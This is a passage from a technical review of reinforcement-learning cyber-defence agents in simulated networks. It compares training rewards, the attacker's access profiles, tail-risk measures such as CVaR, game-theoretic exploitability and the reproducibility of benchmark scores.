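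The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The measures used in simulators cover some of these. CAGE 4's priorities are a rough measure of criticality, and a count of isolated machines gives some idea of reach. None of the three approaches measures reversibility, although some of the defender's actions are much harder to undo than others. A defender can reconnect an isolated machine, but wiping one may destroy work that nobody has backed up.

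The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a UK programme to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. Chismon recommends that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts.

Faster attacks make it harder to wait for a person to decide. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about attackers who use language models to automate parts of their work. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers use familiar methods but work faster and reach more targets.

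*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) presents CISA's alert as a call for speed. The alert specifically asks organisations to designate authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. It does not recommend handing these decisions to an autonomous agent. Approving actions in advance would save time during an attack, and testing them should reveal at least some of the disruption they would cause.

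Not every organisation can easily decide what to disconnect when it gets a security alert. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, who points out that someone at a small water utility may have to work out at 2 a.m. what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security wants practical standards for automated containment, because companies can't counter autonomous attacks just by hiring more people. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials warn that pressure to fix software flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

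The NCSC's and CISA's positions are compatible if people decide in advance which actions are safe to take quickly. An organisation might approve the immediate isolation of any office workstation but require a named person to approve isolating the server that controls its pumps. A gym that measures users' losses could help people draw up such a list, but it could not replace tests on the organisation's own systems, because a simulator may get the consequences of an action wrong. Jankowski has not checked NetForge RL's behaviour against data from real networks, and warns against applying its results to operational systems without further study.

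## Where the defence lets the attacker stay

A defender that rarely disrupts its users may still let the attacker stay on a machine next to the most important one. The ground truth score can't show this because it gives a workstation and a factory's server the same weight. A strategy's risk profile can show it by recording where and how often the attacker gains control, and how often this leads to the final harm, which in CAGE 2 is an Impact on the operational server.

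### Four profiles in MiniCAGE

Bates and colleagues counted how often the attacker gained privileged (root) access in each part of the MiniCAGE network, and how often it carried out an Impact. The figures are averages per 100-step episode. The attacker was always B-line, which takes the shortest route to the operational server.

| Training reward | Operational server | Enterprise hosts | User hosts | All accesses | Share on user hosts | Impacts |
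|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 0.33 | 1.31 | 20.64 | 22.28 | 93% | 0.28 |
| SPN | 3.94 | 2.72 | 22.16 | 28.82 | 77% | 2.56 |
| CDN | 8.12 | 21.80 | 4.20 | 34.12 | 12% | 0.03 |
| SN | 11.55 | 2.25 | 1.07 | 14.87 | 7% | 4.93 |

SP agents confine the attacker almost entirely to user hosts. Under CDN, the standard CAGE 2 reward, 64% of the attacker's accesses are on enterprise hosts and 24% are on the operational server. SN agents protect the server worst, with 78% of accesses on it.

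These figures count how often the attacker takes control of a machine, not how long it stays in control. An attacker that takes a server once and holds it for 50 steps adds one to the count, while one that keeps losing the server and takes it ten times in all adds ten. A low count can therefore be a bad sign. SN agents have the fewest accesses but the worst ground truth score, probably because the attacker keeps the machines it takes. The low count on user hosts under CDN may have a similar cause, since those agents seldom restore user hosts and so the attacker has little need to retake them. A fuller profile would also report how long the attacker spends in each subnet.

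### From access to Impact

CDN agents let the attacker reach the operational server about eight times per episode but almost always prevent an Impact. SP agents allow only 0.33 accesses per episode but 0.28 Impacts, a ratio of 0.85 Impacts per access. The ratio is 0.65 for SPN, 0.43 for SN and about 0.004 for CDN.

None of these ratios is a probability, because one access can allow several Impacts. Suppose the attacker reaches the server once in each of 33 episodes out of 100. It might carry out one Impact in 28 of those episodes, or 14 Impacts in each of two. Both cases average 0.33 accesses and 0.28 Impacts per episode, but the server is disrupted in 28% of episodes in the first case and 2% in the second. The averages show only that at most 28% of SP episodes and 3% of CDN episodes contain an Impact.

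The rewards may explain part of the difference. An SP agent stops earning points once the attacker leaves the user subnet, and an Impact doesn't reduce its reward any further. It also rarely encounters an attacker on the server, so it gets little practice at responding. A CDN agent loses ten points for each Impact and gets plenty of practice. However, SPN adds a penalty for Impacts to the SP reward, and its agents have about nine times as many Impacts as SP agents. Chance in training could be responsible, since it is unclear how many trained policies produced these counts.

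CDN's success depends on the defender's last chance to act. The two sides alternate, so the defender always gets one move between the attacker's escalation to root and its Impact, and a Restore then saves the server. This has to work nearly every time, because with 8.12 accesses per episode, CDN agents would have as many Impacts as SP agents if about one access in 29 led to a single Impact. In CAGE 4, where a Restore takes five steps, a defender that waited this long could be too late.

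### Which profile is riskier?

Bates and colleagues prefer the SP profile, arguing that it fits security goals better because user hosts have the fewest network privileges and matter least to operations. They suggest that further tuning might remove SP's remaining Impacts by helping agents explore more during training. They also consider another explanation, that the best way to protect the operational server above all else is to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck near its target, a strategy they call "untenable" for real networks.

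An operator who cares only about the operational server could reasonably disagree, since CDN agents have about a ninth as many Impacts. The choice depends on how bad an Impact is compared with an access. Let u be the harm from one access to a user host, v the harm from one access to an enterprise host or the operational server, and m the harm from one Impact. The expected harm per episode is then

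SP: 20.64u + 1.64v + 0.28m

CDN: 4.20u + 29.92v + 0.03m

CDN causes less harm when

m > 113v − 66u.

CDN is preferable only if an Impact is more than 113 times as harmful as access to a server, assuming that access to a user host does no harm. If all accesses are equally harmful, the threshold falls to about 47. An Impact might be that much worse for a factory that loses a day's production whenever its server stops. It probably would not be for a company that keeps customer records on its enterprise servers, because an attacker could copy the records during any of the 22 accesses that CDN agents allow there. These thresholds ignore how long each access lasts, and they could change a lot if a few more or fewer SP episodes went badly.

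SP also has an advantage when the attacker is more skilled than the simulated one. A skilled attacker may keep stolen passwords after a restore, and any attacker already near the target has fewer obstacles left. An attacker on a user host still has to take an enterprise server and then the operational server, which gives the defender several chances to stop it.

The simulated attackers are not very good. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* that 40–45% of the attackers' attempts to gain root in the original CAGE 2 gym were on machines where they already had it. The attackers also tend to repeat an attack after it fails. A defender that keeps such an attacker one move away from an Impact may not be able to do the same with one that learns from its failures.

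Claypoole and colleagues also show that a defender need not choose between these two profiles, because it can fight close to the target and still often remove the attacker before it has full control. They tracked the state of every host while two of the best competition entries, CardiffUni and Mindrake, defended the network. B-line rarely infiltrated the user subnet and concentrated on the enterprise subnet, as it does against CDN agents. Both defenders usually cleared an infiltrated machine within one or two steps, and 65–70% of their restores were on machines where the attacker did not yet have root. Decoys also blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker root immediately.

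This adds to the evidence that Bates and colleagues' CDN agents so often let the attacker gain root on enterprise hosts because of incomplete training, not because of the standard reward. The competition entries also have a weakness, since they used Restore on those machines when the milder Remove would have worked just as well.

The values of machines can also change during an incident. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* tests a way to adjust a trained defender without retraining it. The researchers used the three critical servers from Cadet and colleagues' version of CAGE 2, but left them out of the training reward. They then combined the trained policy with another that favours actions protecting the operator's current priority, such as confidentiality:

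probability of an action = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × priority policy.

If the trained policy restores the database server with probability 0.1 and the priority policy with probability 0.6, setting α to 0.5 gives a combined probability of 0.35. An adaptive version changes α as the attack develops. The researchers report that, on networks of 16 to 61 hosts, this protects the chosen priorities much better while largely preserving the original defence.

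Their measure of protection has a drawback for judging risk profiles, though, because it credits the defender for preventing or repairing an attack on an important server but gives no credit when the attacker never reaches it. A defender that repeatedly lets the attacker in and then removes it could therefore score higher than one that confines it to the user hosts.

### What a defender responds to

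A risk profile describes the results of an agent's strategy but not how the agent produces them. The simplest way to start describing how is to report the mix of actions the agent takes. Kiely and colleagues charted this mix for the CAGE 2 entries and found that the top three earned similar rewards with very different strategies. One mainly analysed machines and removed the attacker, while the other two relied on decoys. The charts don't show what the agents were responding to, so a similar mix of actions doesn't establish that two agents behave alike.

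Conversely, two defenders with very different action counts can have much the same risk profile. Claypoole and colleagues found that Mindrake mostly placed decoys while CardiffUni mostly tried to remove the attacker, yet the attacker's infiltrations followed similar patterns against both. About 56% of CardiffUni's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a machine where they could work.

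In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined which information trained CAGE 2 defenders use. In an ablation study, they withheld one type of information at a time and measured the change in reward. The types were the attacker's access to each host, the attacker's scans, and whether the defender's previous action had succeeded.

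Information about the attacker's access mattered most to the defender trained against Meander, the attacker that explores each subnet thoroughly. This defender normally lost about 18 points per episode, but it lost 45 without information about scans and 781 without information about access. A loss that large must include many Impacts, since without them the defender would lose less than seven points per step even if the attacker had root on every machine.

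Foley and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Access information was the most influential input and scan information the second for all three defenders they examined, including two trained against B-line. In the ablation study, however, withholding scan information hurt one of those two especially badly.

The evidence supports the claim that the defenders' choices depend on information about where the attacker is. It does not establish the stronger conclusion drawn from it, that the defenders know they need to remove attackers from hosts. An SP agent and a CDN agent could both depend heavily on this information and still protect different subnets. Explanation methods could help with the dispute over risk profiles if researchers applied them to each subnet separately, for example by withholding only the information about user hosts.

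### When the attacker changes strategy

Foley and colleagues also tested defenders against the attacker they had not trained on. The table gives average losses over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for the Meander specialist and the better of the two B-line specialists.

| Defender | Loss against B-line | Loss against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | 12.95 | 269.64 |
| Meander specialist | 24.91 | 17.71 |

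The B-line specialist does very well against B-line, the attacker it was trained against, and disastrously against Meander. The MiniCAGE profiles may have the same weakness, because Bates and colleagues trained and tested all those agents against B-line. Against Meander, SP might no longer confine the attacker, and CDN might no longer protect the server.

Foley and colleagues address this with a controller that identifies the attacker in the first four steps and then picks the matching specialist. The simplest version classifies an attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts in that time. This rule was right in all 1,000 test episodes, and the combined defender lost about 13 points against B-line and 17 against Meander. But someone who knew the rule could design an attacker that scans only one host at first, waits for the controller to choose the B-line specialist, and then explores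 the network as Meander does.

Researchers use empirical game-theoretic analysis to look for this kind of weakness. They run every defender against every attacker, record the average results in a table like the one above, and treat the table as a game. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. A strategy may be a mixture that picks a policy at random for each episode.

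Foley and colleagues did not analyse their results this way, but their figures can serve as an example. If the defender uses the B-line specialist with probability p, its expected loss is 24.91 − 11.96p against B-line and 17.71 + 251.93p against Meander. The two losses are equal, at 24.6, when p is about 0.027. A defender that can't tell which attack is coming should therefore use the Meander specialist about 97% of the time, although the B-line specialist has the best single result in the table.

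The same table shows how exploitable each specialist is. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster on UK defence research, defines exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching from its current methods to those that work best against the defender. That gain is 269.64 − 12.95, or about 257 points, when the B-line specialist faces B-line, but only about 7 when the Meander specialist faces Meander.

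A table of scripted attackers can't reveal weaknesses that none of them exploits. The double oracle algorithm therefore adds new strategies to the game. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Find the equilibrium among the defenders and attackers collected so far.
2. Train a new attacker against the defenders' equilibrium mixture, and a new defender against the attackers' mixture.
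3. Add any new strategy that is the best response to the other side's mixture, and repeat.

With exact best responses, this process reaches an equilibrium of the full game. Exact best responses are too hard to find in a cyber gym, so researchers use reinforcement learning to approximate them.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, applied the method to trained defenders. Each round of training takes a lot of computation, so they sped up training with potential-based rewards, which don't change which policy is best. They also extended the algorithm so that several learning methods can propose responses in the same round, which lets researchers compare competing designs against a growing set of attackers.

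Miles, one of Palmer's co-authors, reports that a framework of this kind developed by BAE Systems reduced the defenders' exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2, where PPO trained the attackers. In PrimAITE, where a genetic algorithm produced the attackers, exploitability fell from 0.019 to 0.0036. The two gyms use different reward scales, so these figures are not comparable.

Miles interprets the negative figure to mean that the attacker could not win. More precisely, the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing ones. True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current methods. The result is encouraging because the same kind of search had found a large weakness in the original defender, but a stronger attacker might still exist.

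Exploitability also depends on how the game's payoffs value each outcome. If those payoffs come from the standard CAGE 2 reward, a defender can have low exploitability and still let the attacker take enterprise servers repeatedly. Researchers could train new attackers against SP and CDN agents and then count accesses and Impacts again, which would combine the two approaches. MiniCAGE supports this because Emerson and colleagues built it to train attackers as well as defenders. If CDN agents still prevented nearly all Impacts, the case for sacrificing enterprise hosts would be stronger. If a trained attacker got past their last-moment restores, even an operator who cares only about the operational server would have reason to prefer SP.

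## How bad the worst outcomes are

Two defenders can have the same average result even if one fails often but slightly and the other fails rarely but disastrously. A company may recover from dozens of small intrusions but not from one that stops its factory for a week. Researchers therefore also need to measure the worst results, or the tail of the distribution.

### Variance, worst case and conditional value at risk

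*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists variance, the worst outcome, value at risk and conditional value at risk among the measures of risk that reinforcement learning researchers have used.

Variance measures how widely results spread around their average, so unusually good episodes raise it just as unusually bad ones do. The worst case in a test is the result of the single worst episode, and it tends to get worse as researchers run more episodes. Value at risk (VaR) is the threshold at which a chosen fraction of the worst results begins, for example the worst 5%. It doesn't reflect how far beyond the threshold those results fall.

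Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average of the results beyond the threshold:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

X is an episode's reward, α is the chosen fraction and E is the average. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) uses CVaR because it can distinguish between different events in the tail. With a finite number of episodes, researchers average the worst 5% of results.

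Suppose that two agents each defend a network for 100 episodes and lose the following numbers of points:

| Agent | Loss in 95 episodes | Loss in the other 5 | Average loss | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 39 | 20 | 4.4 | 39 |
| B | 21 | 1 | 20 | 4.4 | 21 |

The two agents have the same average and variance, and only the tail measures distinguish them. Agent A is usually slightly better but occasionally loses twice as much, while agent B is usually slightly worse but occasionally does very well.

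CVaR can also hide differences between bad episodes because it averages them. If agent A had lost 20 points in four of its five bad episodes and 115 in the fifth, the average loss would still be 39.

Estimating CVaR takes many episodes. A test of 100 episodes has only five in the worst 5%, and a test of 1,000 has 50. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the rarest events determine CVaR.

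### Risk within one trained policy

A bad result can come from an unlucky episode or from a training run that produced a bad policy. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a separate measure for each. Risk across fixed-policy rollouts (RF) is the CVaR of one trained policy's results over repeated episodes, and risk across runs is the CVaR of final performance over many training runs.

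Risk needs a separate measure from the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because that range leaves out both tails. Good typical performance also doesn't guarantee that the worst outcomes are mild. In one comparison of five algorithms on simulated control tasks, the two with the best median performance did relatively poorly on both the spread and the risk of their finished policies.

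Chan and colleagues apply CVaR to rewards, so the worst results are in the lower tail. Bates and colleagues apply it to the ground truth score, which counts compromised machines, so higher scores are worse. They report lower RF for the best 5% of results and upper RF for the worst 5%. An upper RF of 3.11 means the attacker held an average of 3.11 machines per step in the worst 5% of cases.

Their paper is ambiguous about what those cases are. It defines RF over rollouts of a trained policy, but an appendix describes the same figures as the worst 5% of policies. The results in Yawning Titan show that, in that gym, the cases are individual episodes. When the attacker moves first, the best possible average score is 0.90, which is the average share of steps with an attack. By chance, some 100-step episodes contain more attacks than others. In the worst 5% of episodes, the attacker attacks in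 about 96% of steps, which matches the reported upper RF of 0.96 for SP agents. If the cases were policies, the figure would be about 0.90, because averages over 1,000 episodes would hardly vary between policies.

Another result suggests that Bates and colleagues calculated the tail within each policy and then averaged over policies. When the defender moves first on the 50-node network, 23 of the 25 SP policies keep the attacker out completely. The average score is 1.36, so the other two policies must let the attacker hold an average of about 17 nodes. If they had pooled the episodes of all 25 policies, the worst 5% would all have come from those two, and the upper RF averaged over all network sizes would have been at least 3.4, but the published figure is 0.28.

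The published RF for Yawning Titan thus describes how badly a typical policy does in unlucky episodes, not the danger of deploying one of the two policies that failed. An operator could detect a failed policy by testing it before use. Rare bad episodes are harder to avoid, because they can occur even with a policy that passed its tests.

In MiniCAGE, the tail probably also consists of individual episodes rather than policies' average scores. The 95% confidence interval for the SP agents' average score is only ±0.05 machines. If that interval reflects differences between training runs, a single policy averaging 3.11 would have made it about three times as wide.

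### Opposite results in two gyms

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies. Their results for PPO agents support this in Yawning Titan but not in MiniCAGE:

| Training reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, upper RF | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, upper RF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| SP | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| CDN | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
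| DN | 6.29 | 6.60 | Not run | Not run |
| SN | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

In Yawning Titan, the worst episodes of SP and SPN agents are far better than those of CDN agents. In MiniCAGE, SP and SPN agents do slightly better than CDN agents on average but clearly worse in the worst cases. In the worst 5% of cases, the attacker holds about one more machine per step against SP agents than against CDN agents.

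The agents trained with DQN show the same reversal. In Yawning Titan, the upper RF is 2.38 for SP, 1.50 for SPN and 5.91 for CDN. In MiniCAGE, it is 2.97 for SP, 2.85 for SPN and 2.32 for CDN. Chance in training is an unlikely explanation, because the reversal appears with two quite different learning algorithms.

The results from the two gyms may differ because Yawning Titan's attacker follows a fixed route and its attacks never fail, which gives a PPO agent few chances to be unlucky. In Yawning Titan, each PPO group's upper RF is only 5% to 8% above its average, so the tail figures add almost nothing to the averages. A reward that leads to fewer compromises on average will therefore nearly always appear less risky too.

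MiniCAGE has several subnets and machines with different weaknesses, so an episode can go wrong in more ways. The upper RF in MiniCAGE is 2.4 times the average for SP agents and 1.4 times the average for CDN agents. The MiniCAGE results are therefore better evidence about tail risk, although they come from one network and one attacker.

### A better median and a worse mean

The MiniCAGE agents' results under the standard CAGE 2 reward also suggest that SP agents have a tail of large losses. The sign of this is the gap between the mean and the median reward per step:

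| Training reward | Mean | Median | Mean minus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDN | −0.99 | −1.09 | +0.10 |
| SPN | −1.01 | −0.96 | −0.05 |
| SP | −1.37 | −0.97 | −0.40 |
| SN | −2.25 | −2.04 | −0.21 |

The median is the middle result, so it stays the same however bad the worst results become, while the mean falls. SP has a better median than CDN but a worse mean, which suggests that SP agents usually do better but sometimes lose a great deal.

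Bates and colleagues attribute the large losses to Impacts, each of which loses the defender ten points, but their counts don't fit this explanation well. SP agents allow an average of 0.28 Impacts per episode, which accounts for only 2.8 points, while the gap between their mean and median scores is 40 points per episode (0.40 per step). SPN agents allow about nine times as many Impacts, but their gap is only five points per episode.

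If 5% of episodes caused the whole 40-point gap, each would have to lose about 800 points more than a typical episode. That would require an Impact in most of the episode's 100 steps, which would bring the average across all episodes to nearly four Impacts. The reported average is 0.28. The counts may come from a smaller set of policies than the rewards, perhaps one that includes few of the bad cases, so Impacts could still be the cause, but the published counts can't confirm it.

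Bates and colleagues suggest that more exploration or better tuning would help SP agents. This suggestion applies to these rare losses too, but they didn't test it. Tuning could also improve the CDN agents, whose training was probably incomplete, so it might not close the gap between the two.

Their objection to sacrificing the enterprise machines is a reason to prefer the SP agents' usual behaviour, but it isn't evidence that these agents' worst episodes are less harmful.

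The claim of "lower-risk policies" therefore holds for Yawning Titan, at least on the larger networks, where the differences are substantial. On the two-node network, SPN agents trained with PPO have a slightly worse upper RF than CDN agents (0.98 against 0.90). In MiniCAGE, the claim holds if risk means how often the attacker gets root on servers, but not if it means the number of machines lost in the worst episodes. An operator who could survive many small losses but not a single large one would have reason to choose the CDN agents there.

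### The order of moves

Each tail figure also depends on the test conditions. Bates and colleagues varied the order in which the attacker and defender move, which most gyms keep fixed. The table gives average ground truth scores for PPO agents that could place decoys in Yawning Titan. The last column gives the upper RF for the random order.

| Training reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order | Random order, upper RF |
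|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 | 4.89 |
| SP | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 | 7.38 |
| DN | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 | 12.42 |
| SN | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 | 13.23 |
| CDN | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 | 14.13 |

When the order of moves is random, every group does worse than with either fixed order. SP agents let the attacker hold nearly eight times as many nodes as when the attacker always moves first, but they still do better than the agents trained on dense rewards. The CDN figure is doubtful, because the upper confidence limit the paper gives for it, 12.52, is below the average, and another table gives 17.6. With either figure, CDN does much worse than SP and SPN.

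In the random order, chance decides only who goes first in the first step, and the order then alternates from one step to the next. If the attacker goes first, the moves run attacker, defender, defender, attacker, attacker, defender and so on. Each side therefore regularly gets two moves in a row.

This makes the task harder, but not hard enough to explain the scores. Consider a defender without decoys that restores a compromised node whenever it can. In one step, the attacker adds a node to the one it took at the end of the previous step, for an expected peak of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. In the next step, the defender clears the remaining node and the attacker takes one again, for a peak of 0.9. The average is

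(1.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.35 compromised nodes per step.

SP agents without decoys reach this score on the ten-node network. With decoys, they average 0.99 there. Most of the increase to 6.91 comes from the 50-node network, where SP agents average 26.98. But the best SP policy on that network scores 0.94, so a good defence exists and many training runs failed to find it.

The sharp deterioration of SP agents is partly due to a weakness of PPO at near-default settings on large networks. SP agents trained with DQN average only 1.42 with the random order and SPN agents 1.23, while CDN agents average 8.24.

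Bates and colleagues trained and tested each agent with the same order of moves. Their results show how well agents learn under each order, but not what happens when an agent that has always moved second faces an attacker that moves twice. The outcome could be worse, because the agent would have had no chance to adapt. The researchers recommend the random order as the default for future tests, since real attackers don't take turns. This is sensible, although drawing a new order at each step would test uncertain timing better than a fixed alternation.

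### An attacker focused on disruption

Changing the attacker can affect a defender's losses more than any unlucky episode. Against the harsher attacker that Rice and colleagues built for CAGE 4, KEEP's average score falls from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, so each loses about six times as much as usual.

Rice and colleagues gave the attacker no new abilities and changed only how often it chooses each action and which machines it chooses. It now runs an exploit or escalates to root more often on machines where it can. When it has root on a machine but hasn't finished exploring that machine's subnet, the standard attacker explores half the time, while the modified one explores 5% of the time, uses Impact 55% of the time and degrades services 40% of the time. Its list of priorities also puts 64% of the weight in its choice of machine on those where it already has root.

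Rice and colleagues tested KEEP against several intermediate attackers, which helps to separate the two changes:

| Attacker | KEEP's average loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 187 |
| New choice of actions, machines chosen at random | 317 |
| New choice of actions, 4% of the weight on machines already held | 325 |
| The same with 16% | 539 |
| The same with 32% | 773 |
| The same with 48% | 928 |
| The same with 64% (the full version) | 1,116 |

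The attacker's new choice of actions adds about 130 points to KEEP's loss, and returning to machines it already holds adds about 800 more. The standard attacker moves around the network and often leaves a captured machine alone, which gives the defender time to clean it up before much harm is done. A real attacker who wanted to stop operations would have no reason to leave captured machines alone.

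Testing KEEP against a wider set of attackers would not necessarily have revealed this weakness. Rice and colleagues also ran it against eight attackers from Trident, a framework for testing CAGE 4 defenders. KEEP's average losses ranged from 99 to 206 points, and the highest was only about 10% worse than its average loss against the standard attacker. Treating 206 points as the worst case would have underestimated the loss by a factor of more than five.

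Much of the extra loss was avoidable. Rice and colleagues added a rule that could see the true state of the network and ordered a restore on a compromised machine when the responsible agent was free. The rule recovered 67% of the loss that the new attacker added for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert. No real defender can see the network's true state, but the result suggests that better detection or better use of alerts could help considerably.

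More training against the new attacker helped much less. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against it three times and tested each resulting policy three times. The average gains were 26, 72 and 109 points, at most 12% of the added loss. Longer training or a different design might do better.

The distribution of KEEP's losses also changes with the attacker. Rice and colleagues repeated each episode with the same network but different random choices of action. Against the standard attacker, the standard deviation of the score was 37 points in a typical episode and 335 in the most variable one, so a few episodes cause much of the spread. Against the disruptive attacker, the typical standard deviation rose to 317, so large swings were normal. CVaR from tests against the standard attacker would describe the worst outcomes with that attacker, but would not show how the defender copes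 when a more damaging one makes heavy losses routine.

### Training agents to avoid rare disasters

Researchers can include CVaR in the training goal instead of only measuring it after training. One method maximises the average reward while keeping the CVaR of the losses below a limit. In the earlier example, a limit of 30 points on the worst 5% would rule out agent A and allow agent B. Bates and colleagues leave training with CVaR for future work.

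The method could also help when the simulator is wrong. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR equals the average reward after an opponent has shifted probability towards the worst outcomes as far as a limit allows. For the worst 5%, no outcome can become more than twenty times as likely. Agent A's five bad episodes would then receive all the weight, again giving an average loss of 39. An agent trained on this measure is prepared for a network where its bad outcomes are more common than in the simulator.

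This protection has limits in network defence. An outcome that never occurs in the simulator keeps a probability of zero after any such change, so the agent learns nothing about it. A different attacker makes different choices at hundreds of steps, which can change the probability of a whole episode by far more than a factor of twenty.

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, compared a simple form of CVaR training with ordinary multi-agent PPO in CAGE 4. The CVaR version learns only from the lowest-reward tenth of episodes in each training batch, or from the single worst episode if the batch is small. Silva also tested agents trained with a budget of 50 restores per episode, using a penalty that increases when they exceed the budget and a block on further restores once they have used it up.

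| Defender | Episodes | Average reward | Average of the worst 10% | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 316 |
| CVaR training | 100 | −5,131 | −6,509 | 430 |
| Random actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426 |
| No action | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 |
| Restore budget | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 |

CVaR training led to a worse average than ordinary PPO and a slightly worse tail, although it was meant to improve the tail. Silva concludes that reweighting the worst episodes isn't enough at this length of training, because the agents haven't yet seen enough variety.

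The results are too weak to count against CVaR training in general. The CVaR agents barely outperformed random actions, so they had learned very little. They also trained for half as many episodes as the ordinary PPO agents, and their training discarded most of those episodes. Silva trained each of the two only once. By comparison, a comment in KEEP's training code suggests that KEEP stops improving after about 50,000 episodes.

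The agents exceeded the restore budget in only 0.3% of episodes, but they did worse than a defender that takes no action, both on average and in the worst 10% of episodes. Although limiting restores protects users from one source of disruption, these agents evidently gave up much of their defence to stay within the budget.

Silva also reports that these agents had no "catastrophic" episodes, defined as those with an average alert level above eight. The defender that took no action had none either, despite losing almost 9,000 points in its worst episodes. The alert level can evidently stay low while an attacker does great damage, so it is a poor substitute for measuring the tail of the losses.

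Silva's full design combines the budget with a CVaR term and several other components, and its worst 10% of episodes are worse still, at −11,074. The published CVaR formula may partly defeat its purpose, because it reduces the reward signal from the worst episode in each batch of eight by a tenth, so the agent would learn slightly less from that episode instead of more. A more informative test would train agents with and without a CVaR limit until both defended about as well as KEEP, then compare their worst episodes when facing attackers that neither had faced in training.

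## Whether the measurements can be repeated and compared

A difference between two defenders matters only if it is larger than the difference between two tests of the same defender. Hicks and colleagues report that research applying reinforcement learning to security often lacks the analysis needed to check this. The gap between first and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard is probably too small to pass such a check.

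### Scenarios, random actions and training runs

Scores vary for three reasons. First, each episode has a new network layout and new chance events. Second, the policy usually gives each action a probability and chooses at random according to those probabilities, so it may restore a machine on one occasion and leave it alone on another, even if it observes the same thing. Third, two agents trained in the same way from different random starts end up with different policies. Running more episodes averages out the first two effects, but it can't show how another training run would have turned out.

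Rice and colleagues separated these sources in their audit of CAGE 4. They fixed the software versions for KEEP and H-MARL Expert, ran the released weights on the same 100 scenarios and recorded every step. One random seed (a number that determines a sequence of random choices) set the scenario and another set the policy's choices. When they kept both seeds the same, repeated runs matched to the last digit.

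The averages in repeat tests were close to the published ones. KEEP lost 191.3 points per episode over four tests, compared with the published 193.7, and H-MARL Expert lost 131.3, compared with 129.5.

Individual episodes varied far more. Changing only the policy's seed gave KEEP's score a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the standard deviation between scenarios was 21.03. The policy's share of the variance is therefore

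59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%.

The 95% interval is wide (71.6% to 99.8%), and the share falls to 72% without the five most variable episodes. The share also includes the reactions of the attacker and users. One different action early in an episode changes which machines the attacker can use, and this changes later alerts and the defender's later choices.

Together, the two variances give a standard deviation of about 63 points per episode, so the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 63 / √100 = 6.3 points. The top two leaderboard entries lost 113.81 and 118.46 points, a gap of 4.65. If both vary as much as KEEP, each would need about 1,400 episodes before a gap of that size exceeded the 95% margin of error. Testing them on the same scenarios would reduce this only to about 1,250, because scenarios contribute little of the variance. The gap of about 51 points between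 KEEP and H-MARL Expert is clear after 100 episodes.

Rice and colleagues also compared KEEP with itself. Among four tests on the same scenarios, the two furthest apart differed by 14.9 points. In another pair, one test scored higher than the other in 66 of 100 episodes, a difference that would be statistically significant by a standard test. Against the disruptive attacker, the standard error of a 100-episode average rises to 32.4 points, so small improvements are even harder to detect.

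The competition's evaluation script sets the random seed for the scenario but not for the policy, so the same command can give different scores. Rice and colleagues ran one two-episode command twice and got average losses of 196.5 and 181 points. Setting the policy's seed would take one extra line of code. KEEP's own copy of the script has another fault in its parallel mode. With 12 processes, a test of 100 episodes covers at most 12 different scenarios. Rice and colleagues know of no published score from this mode.

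### Sampling actions or taking the likeliest one

A trained policy can run in sampling mode, where it picks each action at random according to the probabilities it assigns, or in greedy mode, where it always takes the most likely action. Rice and colleagues ran the same KEEP weights on the same scenarios in both modes. The average score fell from −187 in sampling mode to −552 in greedy mode.

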